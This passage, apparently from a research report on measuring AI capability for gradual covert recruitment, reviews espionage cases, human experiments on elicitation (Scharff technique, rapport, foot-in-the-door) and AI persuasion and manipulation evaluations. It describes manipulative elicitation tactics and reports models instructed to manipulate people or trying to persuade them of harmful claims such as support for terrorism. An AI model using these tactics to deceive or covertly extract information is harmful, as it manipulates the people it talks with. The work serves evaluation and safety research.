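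A similar relationship developed in person between Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defense contractor in Hawaii, and a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student he met at a conference in 2011. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) recounts that she asked for help with her research, and that he took classified documents home to check before he answered. He got more than seven years in prison, and prosecutors never charged her.

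### The recruit who was deceiving the CIA

In the GTPROLOGUE case, the recruit manipulated the CIA. GTPROLOGUE was the CIA's codename for Aleksandr Zhomov, a KGB officer who offered to spy for it in Moscow. Writing in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*, Alexander Orleans (2025) reconstructs the operation from public sources. By 1987 the CIA had lost many of its Soviet sources because Aldrich Ames had sold their names, and the KGB wanted the CIA to blame the losses on something else.

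One night in May 1987, on the train from Moscow to Leningrad, Zhomov gave Jack Downing, the CIA's Moscow chief, a long note and recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife. He wrote that he was tired of the Soviet system, that his marriage was failing and that he wanted to go to America. He also dictated how they would communicate. On Friday nights Downing was to leave his car unlocked outside one of several restaurants or cinemas, and Zhomov, whose job was to watch him, would exchange papers with him using a briefcase left inside.

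Zhomov then established his credentials. He warned that the KGB was about to send the CIA a series of false volunteers, and it did. He also supplied an accurate list of the lost sources, but attributed the losses to brilliant KGB surveillance and careless CIA work. The CIA knew that the volunteers were false but ran them anyway, because turning them away might have exposed Zhomov. Running them took up most of the Moscow station's time.

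Some CIA officers doubted him from the beginning. A rule of thumb that the KGB never used its own staff officers as bait counted in his favor. Orleans thinks Ames had probably told the KGB about this rule. Counterintelligence officers wanted to ask him hard questions, but some of their superiors worried that this would "make him mad." When he did get questions, he answered vaguely or said he was saving his best material until he was safely out. In late 1989 a defector who knew him said that he was happily married. By April 1990 the five people at headquarters who knew of the case were taking a straw poll after every exchange, and a majority believed in him about half the time. That July the CIA gave him a passport and a route through Estonia, but he didn't turn up. In a last note, he complained that the false identity was too risky.

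Zhomov controlled the relationship by deciding when they made contact, usually about once a month on a Friday that Downing could not predict. The two sides apparently never had a long conversation in person, so the CIA had to judge him mostly by what he wrote. A language model that recruits people by text would have the same difficulty, and a target who realized what it was doing could lie to it indefinitely.

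An evaluator who counted Zhomov's disclosures without checking them would have rated PROLOGUE a success for three years. Even checking them would not have exposed the deception at first, because his early facts were true and the lie was in the explanation he gave with them. A score for elicitation should therefore subtract, or at least report separately, the false things the operator came to believe.

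### What exposed cases can prove

These cases prove that slow recruitment has happened, but they can't show how often it works, because a recruitment that nobody discovers leaves no public record. The exposures also owed much to chance. Gast might have continued spying if East Germany had survived. In the trial of an embassy employee, another Romeo case reported by The Independent, prosecutors relied on files found at Stasi headquarters after the Berlin Wall fell. Marta Velazquez, a Cuban agent since 1983, befriended and recruited her fellow graduate student Ana Montes, who became the top Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. As Herbig notes, Velazquez's part did not become public until 2013, so any earlier study of open records would have missed the friendship that led to Montes's recruitment.

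Failed approaches are even harder to find, because people who ignore a strange message or stop replying rarely tell anyone. Yeo's 400 resumes are the closest thing to a count of his potential recruits, but the statement does not include how many of those people he pursued. Three Americans wrote for him or gave him information, which would be a high success rate if he seriously tried to recruit ten people and a low one if he tried three hundred.

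Many spies volunteer rather than being recruited. Herbig's study for the US Defense Personnel and Security Research Center covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses. She could classify how 207 of them began, and 120 of those (58%) volunteered. The share was 51% for those who began between 1947 and 1979, 64% for the 1980s, and 59% for 1990 to 2015. Of the other 87, friends or relatives brought in 30 and foreign intelligence services recruited 57, a little over a quarter of the 207.

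These figures have biases. Her most recent group includes people who leaked to the press or broke export laws, and "volunteer" means something different for them. Volunteers may also be easier to catch, because they usually contacted a foreign embassy, and the FBI watches embassies. If so, patient recruitment is more common among all spies than among convicted ones. Because some people volunteer without being recruited, a test also needs a control group.

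Herbig calls it heartening that long spying careers have become rarer. Of the spies who began before 1980, 37% lasted five years or more, compared with 18% of those who began after 1989. Some of that decline may be real, but someone who began in 2013 could not have completed five years by the end of the study period, and undiscovered spies aren't in the data. The same bias could make online recruitment look faster than it is, because careless people like Wei and Slater get caught early.

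### What the cases suggest measuring

Even a biased set of cases can show which variables to record. The four recruitments differ a great deal on all of them.

| Target | Channel | First favor | First sensitive request | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gast | In person, later also radio and couriers | Student names and gossip, from about 1968 | Institute papers, then BND documents from 1973 | None |
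| Yeo's Army officer | Job advertisement, app, then meetings | A report on Afghanistan, 2018 or 2019 | Planned for November 2019, never made | $2,000 or more |
| Wei | Social media, then encrypted apps, with some calls | Reporting ships in dock, within 8 days | The same request, in Wei's own opinion | Over $12,000 in 18 months |
| Slater | Email and dating-site messages | An opinion on a news report, by March 7, 2022 | What the screens showed, March 11 | None in the court papers |

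Elapsed time is the obvious measure to start with, but it is less exact than it looks. Sources disagree by more than a year about when PROLOGUE began, and the indictment dates Slater's first contact only to "in or about February." It also doesn't show much about how much two people talked. Slater may have exchanged more words with his contact in two months than Zhomov did with the CIA in three years. A test can record both the number of days and the number of messages, but the public files almost never include both.

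It would be better to judge the size of each request by whether the target is allowed to grant it and how serious the consequences would be for him if his employer found out. Official secrecy labels are a poor measure. When the FBI arrested Wei, he described what he had shared as unclassified, but a jury still convicted him of espionage. In Herbig's most recent group, 43% held no security clearance when they began spying.

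A target's actions can show whether he is keeping the relationship secret. Bishop reported his lover on an official form under a masculine version of her name. Wei confided in a friend in the first days and later deleted messages and accounts at his handler's request. A researcher can observe whether the target mentions the new acquaintance to anyone, and whether he keeps quiet when asked to. In old cases, the absence of such details from the record means little, because Herbig warns that investigators often withhold how a spy communicated, to protect their own methods.

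Moving to a private channel is easier to score because it either happens or it doesn't, and it has a date. Wei switched on the ninth day, a day after his friend told him to break off contact. But people also change apps for ordinary reasons, so the move is informative only if the target has reason to think the new channel is for hiding things. It also matters who suggests the move, because a target who proposes it has gone further than one who follows a link.

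Payment makes the other factors harder to assess. Wei earned roughly $670 a month, and the trial evidence doesn't show whether he would have spied for Big Brother Andy without the money. Gast took nothing, and 68% of Herbig's most recent group received no payment, so money isn't necessary. But when a target is paid, the money could explain compliance that an evaluator would otherwise attribute to the relationship. To separate the two, researchers would have to pay some targets and not others for the same request.

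## Experiments on how people elicit information and escalate requests

We can't tell whether cultivating the Army officer made a difference, because we don't know what would have happened if Yeo had asked for secrets on the first day. Psychologists can make this kind of comparison by randomly assigning volunteers to different approaches and counting what each group reveals or agrees to. They have done this for two of the abilities that a recruiter who works gradually needs, drawing out information and escalating requests. For rapport, some of the most relevant evidence comes from recordings of real informants, where the stakes were high but the approaches weren't randomly assigned.

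### Scharff's method, taken apart

Hanns Scharff questioned captured Allied airmen for the German air force in the Second World War and became known for getting information through friendly conversation. He noticed that prisoners tended to follow three rules: say little, work out what the interrogator is after and withhold it, and don't bother to hide what he already knows. The third rule made prisoners vulnerable because they could only guess what the interrogator knew, and he could influence their guess.

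Psychologists have broken his method into five tactics. The interviewer is friendly, which corresponds to "liking" in RASCLS. He doesn't press for answers. He begins by recounting what he already knows, so that he seems to know more. He makes claims for the source to confirm or deny instead of asking questions. He treats new information as old or unimportant. According to CREST, a British center for research on security threats, the recounting helps because a source who wants to seem cooperative can't just repeat what she has heard and has to add something.

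All five show up in a transcript. A researcher can count the questions and claims and calculate what share of the known facts the interviewer stated first, as easily when the interviewer is a language model as when it is a person.

*Eliciting intelligence from sources* (Granhag, Cancino Montecinos and Oleszkiewicz, 2015) tested the technique with 93 participants in a role-play that later studies reuse. Each participant reads about a planned terrorist attack and plays an informant who needs police help to leave the country but has close ties to the plotters. The informant must avoid saying too much, but loses the help if he says too little. The interviewer already knows some of the facts. Studies usually compare the technique with the "direct approach," a mix of open and specific questions.

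*Eliciting human intelligence* (Oleszkiewicz, 2016) reports three experiments of this kind. In *Eliciting information from small cells of sources*, Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and Kleinman used groups of three sources who learned about the plot together and then spoke to the interviewer one at a time. In *Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing* (2017), Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman interviewed each source three times. In *Eliciting information from human sources* (2017), the same researchers trained police officers who work with informants.

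| Experiment | People | New information, Scharff against comparison | What sources believed about their own disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| By phone | 60 sources | More | Scharff sources underestimated it, the others overestimated it |
| Face to face, lying allowed | 119 sources | More when the claims were correct | Same pattern |
| Sources who varied in willingness and knowledge | 200 sources | More, especially from the less cooperative | Scharff sources underestimated it |
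| Groups of three | 180 sources | Equal | Scharff sources underestimated it, the others overestimated it |
| Three interviews each | 66 sources | More in total | The others overestimated it; the Scharff underestimate was not significant |
| Police handlers, half of them trained | 64 handlers | More | Fairly accurate with trained handlers, too high with untrained ones |

*A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique* (Luke, 2020) covers the whole set of experiments and concludes that the technique elicits more new information, makes the interviewer seem more knowledgeable, and leads people to underestimate what they have revealed. However, the experiments in the table all come from one circle of collaborators, and most compared the technique with a fixed protocol of direct questions, which a good interviewer might not follow.

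It is also hard to tell which of the technique's five parts make it effective, because most experiments test all five together. Claims are the exception, because some experiments have varied them separately. May, Granhag and Oleszkiewicz, in *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique*, interviewed 90 people by phone, some with direct questions and the rest with one of two versions of the technique that differed only in the claims. The face-to-face experiment in the table made a similar comparison. Interviewers whose claims were always correct got more new information than those who mixed correct and incorrect ones. This makes the tactic less useful, because an interviewer who always knows the correct claim doesn't need to have it confirmed. A language model that invents plausible details about someone's employer would often make incorrect claims, as the less successful interviewers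 did.

The advantage is also smaller when the comparison group is professionals. In a test like the one with police handlers, 37 Norwegian military intelligence officers each phoned two students playing informants. Some of the officers had just received two and a half hours of training in the technique. Each pair of students held 30 facts that were new to the officer. Trained officers got 9.8 of them on average and untrained officers 8.3, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .14), even though untrained officers asked about 34 questions per call and trained officers 7.5. The training mainly changed what the students thought had happened in the calls. Across all the calls, neither the number of questions nor the share of known facts the officer stated at the start was related to how much new information came out.

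### Three measures of a successful elicitation

These researchers define elicitation by three outcomes, which they score separately: how much new and accurate information the interviewer obtained, how much new information the source believes he gave, and how well the source can tell what the interviewer was trying to learn.

Researchers measure how much new information a source reveals by listing every fact in the source's briefing, removing those the interviewer already had, and counting how many of the rest appear in the transcript. This is easy because the researchers invented the secrets and have a complete list of them. But the method gives every fact equal weight, whether it is the time of an attack or the color of a car.

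For the second, the source gets the list twice after the interview. On one copy he marks what he said, and on the other what he thinks the interviewer already knew. Whatever he marked on the first copy and not on the second is what he believes he gave away. The gap is then

gap = believed new facts − actual new facts

The gap is the number of new facts a person believes he revealed minus the number he did reveal, so a negative gap means that he gave away more than he realizes. In the Norwegian officers' test, students who spoke to an untrained officer believed they had revealed 7.3 new facts but had revealed 4.2, a gap of +3.1. Students who spoke to a trained officer believed they had revealed 5.4 but had revealed 4.9, a gap of +0.5. The technique therefore removed most of the overestimate, but it did not make the average student underestimate what he had given away.

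The lists also show where the overestimate came from. Every officer began with 12 facts. Students who spoke to untrained officers thought the officers had only 5.5, so they counted some facts as new that the officer already had. Students who spoke to trained officers thought they had 13.7, slightly too many. Most of the effect on the gap may therefore come from what people believe the interviewer knows, with little change in how well they keep track of their own words. The engineer might make either error. He might forget that he mentioned the failing component, or he might remember but assume that the stranger had already read about it in a trade magazine.

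This gap is the measure that tests of AI systems most need, because a count of disclosed facts can't tell elicitation from an interview. The gap also bears on the harm. An engineer who knows what he has given away can warn his employer, while one who doesn't know will go on as before. It costs little to measure, since the transcript supplies one half and a short questionnaire the other. Three precautions follow from the human results:

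- Researchers should compare the gap with that of a control group, because zero is not the natural baseline. People who answer direct questions tend to overestimate.
- They should match beliefs and disclosures fact by fact, because totals can agree by accident. A source might wrongly believe that he gave away something trivial and overlook the one thing that mattered.
- In a test with several sessions, the questionnaire should come after the last one, or go to a separate group after each. Asking someone what he has revealed is a good way to make him careful.

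Researchers can measure the third outcome in two ways, which may give different results. They can ask the source to rate, from 1 to 7, how easy it was to tell what the interviewer wanted, or they can have him list the interviewer's aims and compare his list with the interviewer's own. In the Norwegian test, students found the untrained officers easier to read (5.3 against 4.0), but they correctly listed only 37% of the untrained officers' aims and 36% of the trained officers'. Students who felt they had seen through the officer were no better at identifying his aims. A test that only asks people whether they felt probed would therefore measure their confidence rather than their accuracy.

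### Invented secrets

Most of the people who play sources are students, who learned their secret half an hour earlier and have little to lose by telling it. In the Norwegian test, they received about $23 and could earn another $55 for balancing the two demands well. They had the briefing sheet in front of them throughout the call. Telling the secret would not send anyone to prison or betray a friend.

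This could bias the results in either direction. Real sources have stronger reasons to keep quiet, and the students who faced professionals revealed only a fifth to a quarter of the new information. But real sources have no sheet to consult and have known their secrets for years, so they may be worse at remembering which ones they have mentioned and to whom.

A more serious problem is that every participant knew they were being interviewed, whereas the engineer thought he was grumbling about suppliers with a friend. The students expected the interviewer to seek information and had instructions to supply some of it, so he could mislead them about which facts he wanted but not about whether he wanted any. Strictly speaking, these experiments test skilled interviewing. Researchers could fix this by telling participants that the conversation is about something else and explaining afterward, but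 that raises ethical questions that the role-play avoids.

The interviews were also short. Officers in the Norwegian test had 20 minutes, a limit the researchers set partly to put extracting information ahead of building a relationship. The experiment with three interviews is closer to a recruitment, but a source who meets the same interviewer three times has still not made a friend. (Shaffer, Matuku and Evans (2025), a different team, have since taken up the same question in *Repeated interrogations of sources of human intelligence using the Scharff technique*.)

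### Rapport in police calls to informants

Real informants have relationships with the people who question them. Nunan, Stanier and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of rapport on intelligence yield*, obtained recordings of 105 phone calls between seven police handlers and seven informants in one English force. The calls lasted seven minutes on average, and the handlers did not know at the time that anyone would analyze them.

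The researchers counted three kinds of behavior by the handler. Attention included paraphrasing, follow-up questions, summaries and small noises of encouragement. Positivity covered empathy, humor, reassurance, small talk about family or hobbies, and sharing something personal. Coordination covered agreement, well-placed pauses and explaining what would happen next. The researchers also counted every crime-related detail the informant gave. A remark that a woman was driving a car and dealing drugs in London at about nine would count as seven details.

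Total rapport correlated with the number of details at r = .69, statistically accounting for 48% of the variation. The correlation was stronger for attention (.83) and weaker for coordination (.21) and positivity (.19). The correlation for positivity, the part of rapport that most people would call friendliness, just missed statistical significance.

A correlation of .83 is very high for research on human behavior, and it may partly reflect the length of the calls, because it compares raw counts and longer calls have room for more of both. The average call contained 47 rapport behaviors and 87 details, or about 7 and 12 a minute. If every call had those same rates and neither influenced the other, a four-minute call would contain 27 behaviors and 50 details, and a ten-minute call would contain 67 and 124. The two counts would correlate perfectly even though rapport had no effect on the number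 of details.

Call length can't fully explain the correlation, because positivity should then have correlated strongly too, unless most of it comes in the greeting and the goodbye. Reverse causation could better explain the result for attention. A handler can only paraphrase, summarize or murmur "uh huh" when the informant has said something, so an informant who reports more gives the handler more chances to show attention. Dividing the counts of rapport behaviors and details by the length of the call would control for call length. To test for reverse causation, researchers could check whether rapport in one call predicts the details given in the next.

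The weak result for friendliness is harder to interpret. Nunan and colleagues note that an earlier study of 82 police interviews with suspects in sexual offense cases found the same pattern. But the informants in Nunan and colleagues' study were already cooperating and knew their handlers. Friendliness may have mattered a great deal in the first month and not much by the time of the recordings. The sample also included no informants who stopped calling, so it can't show whether friendliness kept people from leaving. Attention is hard to measure usefully in language models because they paraphrase and ask follow-up questions in almost every reply. A count of these behaviors would be high even for a model that was obtaining no information.

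In reciprocal self-disclosure, which falls under positivity, one person reveals something about themselves and the other responds with something comparable, as the engineer did when the stranger complained about late suppliers. Nancy Collins and Lynn Miller's 1994 meta-analysis linked self-disclosure to liking. Other research cited by Nunan and colleagues found that it reduced inaccuracies in witnesses' accounts and helped people reach agreement in electronic negotiations. The negotiation finding is the most relevant here because it suggests that the effect persists when people can't see or hear each other.

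Police handlers have to limit what they disclose about themselves. They can mention a favorite football team but not their children's school, and they sometimes develop a cover story so they have something to share. A model posing as a person can share only cover stories, so everything it confides is deceptive, even details that would be innocent coming from a friend. An evaluator can record both whether the target's disclosures follow the persona's and whether they contain anything the operator wanted, since a target may respond to the persona's invented divorce by talking about his own but never mention his work.

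### A foot in the door

The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments on commitment escalation in 1966. In one, a caller asked housewives in Palo Alto, California, a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards to list their household products. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% (19 of 36) agreed, compared with 22% (8 of 36) of those who got the large request without any earlier call.

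Two more groups make the experiment especially useful. Some women had agreed to answer the questions but the caller never asked them, and 33% of this group accepted the large request. Others had only heard the caller describe his organization, without any request, and 28% accepted. The caller was as familiar to them as to the women who had answered questions, so familiarity by itself explained little of the difference. (It was one short phone call, which is hardly a friendship.)

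In the other experiment, which produced the famous result, researchers asked householders to put a large, ugly sign on the front lawn. Of those who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving, 76% said yes, compared with 17% of those who had received no earlier request. Just under half agreed when the small request had been about a different subject or had involved a petition instead of a sign. A different person made the second request, so affection for the person asking doesn't explain the higher rate of agreement. Both experiments recorded only whether people agreed, and the researchers never searched the cupboards or put up the large signs.

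Later researchers have found much smaller effects. Dillard and colleagues (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, combined the studies available at the time and estimated a correlation of .17 between receiving the small request and accepting the large one, even under the best conditions. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, looked only at prosocial requests, such as volunteering or giving to charity, and found an effect of 0.44 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.59. When converted to odds in the usual way, effects of these sizes would have raised acceptance in the cupboard experiment from 22% to about 35% and 39% respectively, compared with the 53% that Freedman and Fraser found.

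The foot-in-the-door effect may be weaker among strangers today than earlier estimates suggest. In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2019) repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 it worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and people had become less compliant overall. They add that no one has reproduced the original effect size. People may have grown warier of unknown callers. If so, a recruiter who first becomes a friend might do better than these results suggest, but the experiments didn't test that.

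Averages can also hide opposite reactions. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argues that a small request sets off several psychological processes at once. People who have said yes may come to see themselves as helpful and want to stay consistent, but they may also resent being asked again. Depending on which processes are stronger, the small request can increase compliance with a later one, reduce it or have no effect. An evaluator should therefore report both the average effect and how many targets became less willing after the small request.

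Dillard and colleagues found that the effect of starting with a small request did not depend on the delay before the second request, so it could in principle carry over from one session to another. The reverse method, in which someone makes an outrageous request and then retreats to a modest one, worked only when the second request followed quickly. The effect of starting small depended on whether the first request came with an incentive. Yeo and Big Brother Andy both paid for the first favor, so their cases are a poor match for experiments in which people helped for nothing.

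These experiments differ from espionage most in what people are asked to do. Dillard and colleagues found that the method worked only when the request was prosocial, and a request for a confidential test report isn't. Ferguson and colleagues also combined 132 results, from 14,443 people, on how people behave after doing something *wrong*, or recalling or imagining doing so. They found no reliable tendency to do wrong again. When the next opportunity was to do something good, people were somewhat more likely to take it, as if to make amends.

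This evidence only weakly supports the idea, common to the recruitment manuals, that a first small breach makes a person more likely to commit another. It doesn't refute the idea either, because misconduct in a laboratory doesn't expose anyone to blackmail, and an engineer who sends a test report to an editor may not think he is doing wrong. But it complicates the use of proxy tasks. A test that escalates from one harmless favor to another measures the kind of escalation with the strongest evidence, and a model that does well on it may do worse when the target knows he should refuse the last request.

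## Tests of AI influence in a single conversation, and what they miss

Researchers have tested language models on persuasion far more often than on elicitation or escalating requests. In most of these tests, people rate their agreement with an opinion, talk with a model by text for about ten minutes, and rate their agreement again. Thousands of people can take part, so the results are much more precise than those from role-played interviews with a few dozen students. But such a short test can't reproduce most of what happened to the engineer, who wasn't asked for a confidential document until the sixth week.

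### OpenAI's early tests

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023), its policy on dangerous capabilities, made persuasion one of four risks to track in new models, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. OpenAI described three persuasion tests in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

The ChangeMyView test is named after a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A model wrote replies to such posts, and human raters graded them alongside replies from forum members. By the end of 2024, a reply from one of OpenAI's better models had roughly an 80 to 90% chance of being rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply. The raters only judged how persuasive each reply was, so the test didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Anthropic's *Measuring the persuasiveness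 of language models* (April 2024) measured changes of opinion by having people rate a claim before and after reading a short argument for it, but the readers couldn't reply to the argument.

The other two tests had two models talk to each other. In MakeMePay, one played a con artist and the other played someone with $100 to spare. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, did well at getting paid but received smaller sums than other models because it tended to ask for only two or three dollars. It would therefore rank higher by number of payments than by total dollars received. Commitment escalation also starts with a small request, but the test ended before the con artist could come back and ask for more.

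In MakeMeSay, one model tried to get another to say a particular word without saying it first, and lost if the other model guessed the word. This is the closest test in this section to elicitation, because it scores both what the target said and whether the target noticed. But the target was a model, and the word was an ordinary one that it had no reason to protect.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework and stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under the new criteria, a tracked risk must be measurable and severe, among other things, and its harm must be either instantaneous or irremediable. The harm from slow recruitment is not instantaneous, but it can be irremediable, because nobody can take back a document once a foreign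 government has read it.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

OpenAI compared its models with forum members or with each other. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against much stronger opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical, and the researchers measured every effect relative to that group.

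| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the topics, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
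| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, about 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points on average. No layperson or debater matched that, and the best of them, a coached debater, reached 9.9. The coaching tool let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, debaters made about 50% more claims per conversation, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

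The AI's lead came from how much information it delivered and how fast. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

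This finding, that the slowed-down AI still argued as well as coached champions, matters more for covert recruitment than the AI's overall win. An operator who wants a model to pass as a person must give up the speed and length that produced the AI's lead. A supposed radio enthusiast who sends 294 words in under a second is obviously a machine, and Gressel and colleagues had to slow their agent down for that reason.

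The total number of claims explained 75% of the variation in opinion change, more than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The correlation between a persuader's share of false claims and participants' suspicion of lying was 0.05. A score based only on how far opinions moved therefore can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

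Human persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than those built on facts. This is some evidence against the idea that people keep a natural advantage over AI in rapport. But people have little opportunity to build rapport in 14 minutes of discussing public policy with a stranger, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

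The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants talked for about ten minutes with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The AI had been told to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

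Participants also rated the AI higher on commitment escalation, by 12.6 points out of 100. This difference probably isn't relevant to recruitment, because they rated the AI higher on all 14 items in the questionnaire. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given higher ratings across all the items simply because they felt convinced.

In September 2026, the researchers surveyed everyone again. The AI's effect on opinions, relative to the control group, had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 a median of ten months after the conversation. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

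### Google's study of manipulation

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to persuade with information. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether a model changes more minds when it is instructed to manipulate people. They ran nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India).

Participants considered a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two dietary supplements. About a third of them read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI. The rest exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. For half of these people, the model also had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. For the other half, it had only the goal and instructions not to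 deceive anyone or invent facts.

The researchers recorded two kinds of belief change. A belief *flipped* if someone crossed 50 on a 100-point scale to reach the model's side. It *strengthened* if someone who was already neutral or in agreement moved further toward the model's side. These categories are easy to understand, but they ignore the size of the change, so a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip and a move from 5 to 45 does not.

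They also measured two kinds of behavior. One was agreeing to something in principle, such as signing a petition or talking to a financial adviser. In the other, participants believed they were giving up real bonus money for a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. They learned afterward that the charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

For each outcome, Akbulut and colleagues report an odds ratio:

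OR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the share of people who showed the outcome after talking to the model, and p₀ is the share who showed it after reading the cards. A ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards. Suppose 20% of card readers and 33% of those who talk to the model show the outcome. The odds are then 0.25 and about 0.49, so the ratio is about 2. But a rise from 1% to 2% also gives a ratio of about 2, so judging how many people a model would affect requires the raw shares, which the study also provides.

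The next table shows which differences were statistically significant.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Model beat cards under both instructions | Model beat cards under both, and did best when told to manipulate | Model with only a goal did *worse* than cards |
| Belief flipped | Model beat cards under both | Model beat cards under both | Model did best when told to manipulate |
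| Agreed in principle | Model beat cards under both | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gave up money | No clear difference | Model beat cards under both | No clear difference |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, so a low score in one domain is poor evidence that a model is safe in another. Part of the difference may be because the cards in the health experiments, which took the form of focus group reviews, were unusually convincing and therefore harder for the model to beat. Participants either talked to the model or read cards, so the design can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of having a conversation. A group of human persuaders, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues used, would have helped separate the two.

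To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check each reply for eight manipulative tactics. They tested this judge on 499 replies with 5,401 annotations from crowd workers and experts. They used it only on replies from the policy experiments, because they had validated it in that domain. The finding that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy is therefore best supported in policy, where instructions to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies containing a tactic but did not significantly change any outcome.

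Appeals to fear or guilt seem to have backfired, since people who received them were less likely to move toward the model's position. Disparaging an out-group or casting doubt on the person's surroundings was associated with more belief change. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number they tested. Causation may also run the other way, since a model might turn to guilt after a person resists its arguments. An evaluator could check the transcripts to see whether the guilt came before or after the resistance.

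Results also differed between countries on every outcome. Indian participants were more likely than the others to agree to an action or give up money in the policy and health experiments, although their beliefs strengthened less often. A test that measured only beliefs would therefore have ranked the countries incorrectly on willingness to act. Researchers measuring recruitment should record targets' actions as well as their stated beliefs.

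Google uses this method to test its own models and published results for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. King describes Google's threshold for harmful manipulation as exploratory and says the company plans to study audio, video, images and agentic capabilities next. She does not mention conversations spread over several days.

Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was more effective. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) object that some of the error bars covered almost the whole chart. On average, the odds that a participant's belief would flip were more than twice as high with Gemini 3 Pro as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the samples were too small to rule out chance. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the newer model was most likely more effective.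 They are right to criticize the error bars, but such imprecise estimates are also weak evidence for an increase. A company that wants to rule out a dangerous increase has to decide beforehand how large an increase would concern it, then recruit enough participants to detect one of that size.

### Willingness to try

Kowal and colleagues, who work at or with the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, measure whether a model tries to persuade someone, rather than whether it succeeds. Their test gives the model a statement, an instruction to persuade someone of it, and an opening message from a person who disagrees. The statements range from harmless opinions about desserts to support for terrorism and child abuse. The test needs no human participants, so it can include statements that would be unethical to test on real people.

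In August 2025, even the most cautious of four leading models tried to persuade in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. By February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, but Gemini 3 Pro tried in nearly all of them, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Gemini 3 Pro was set to reason longer before answering, its rate fell from about 90% to about 25%, while the other two models stayed near zero at both settings. Developers have since released newer models, but the result shows that an attempt rate can mislead if the tester doesn't report the settings.

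These results don't transfer well to gradual recruitment. A model can refuse to argue for terrorism because the argument itself is harmful. But if an operator asks it to chat with someone about old radios, it has no reason to refuse, and the stranger's first two weeks of messages would easily pass this test. To test recruitment, researchers would have to reveal more and more of the purpose to the model, from a friendly chat to a plan to obtain a test report, and record when it stops helping. Even if a model stopped early, that would protect people only if operators couldn't switch to one that kept helping.

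### Experts who did not credit the agent

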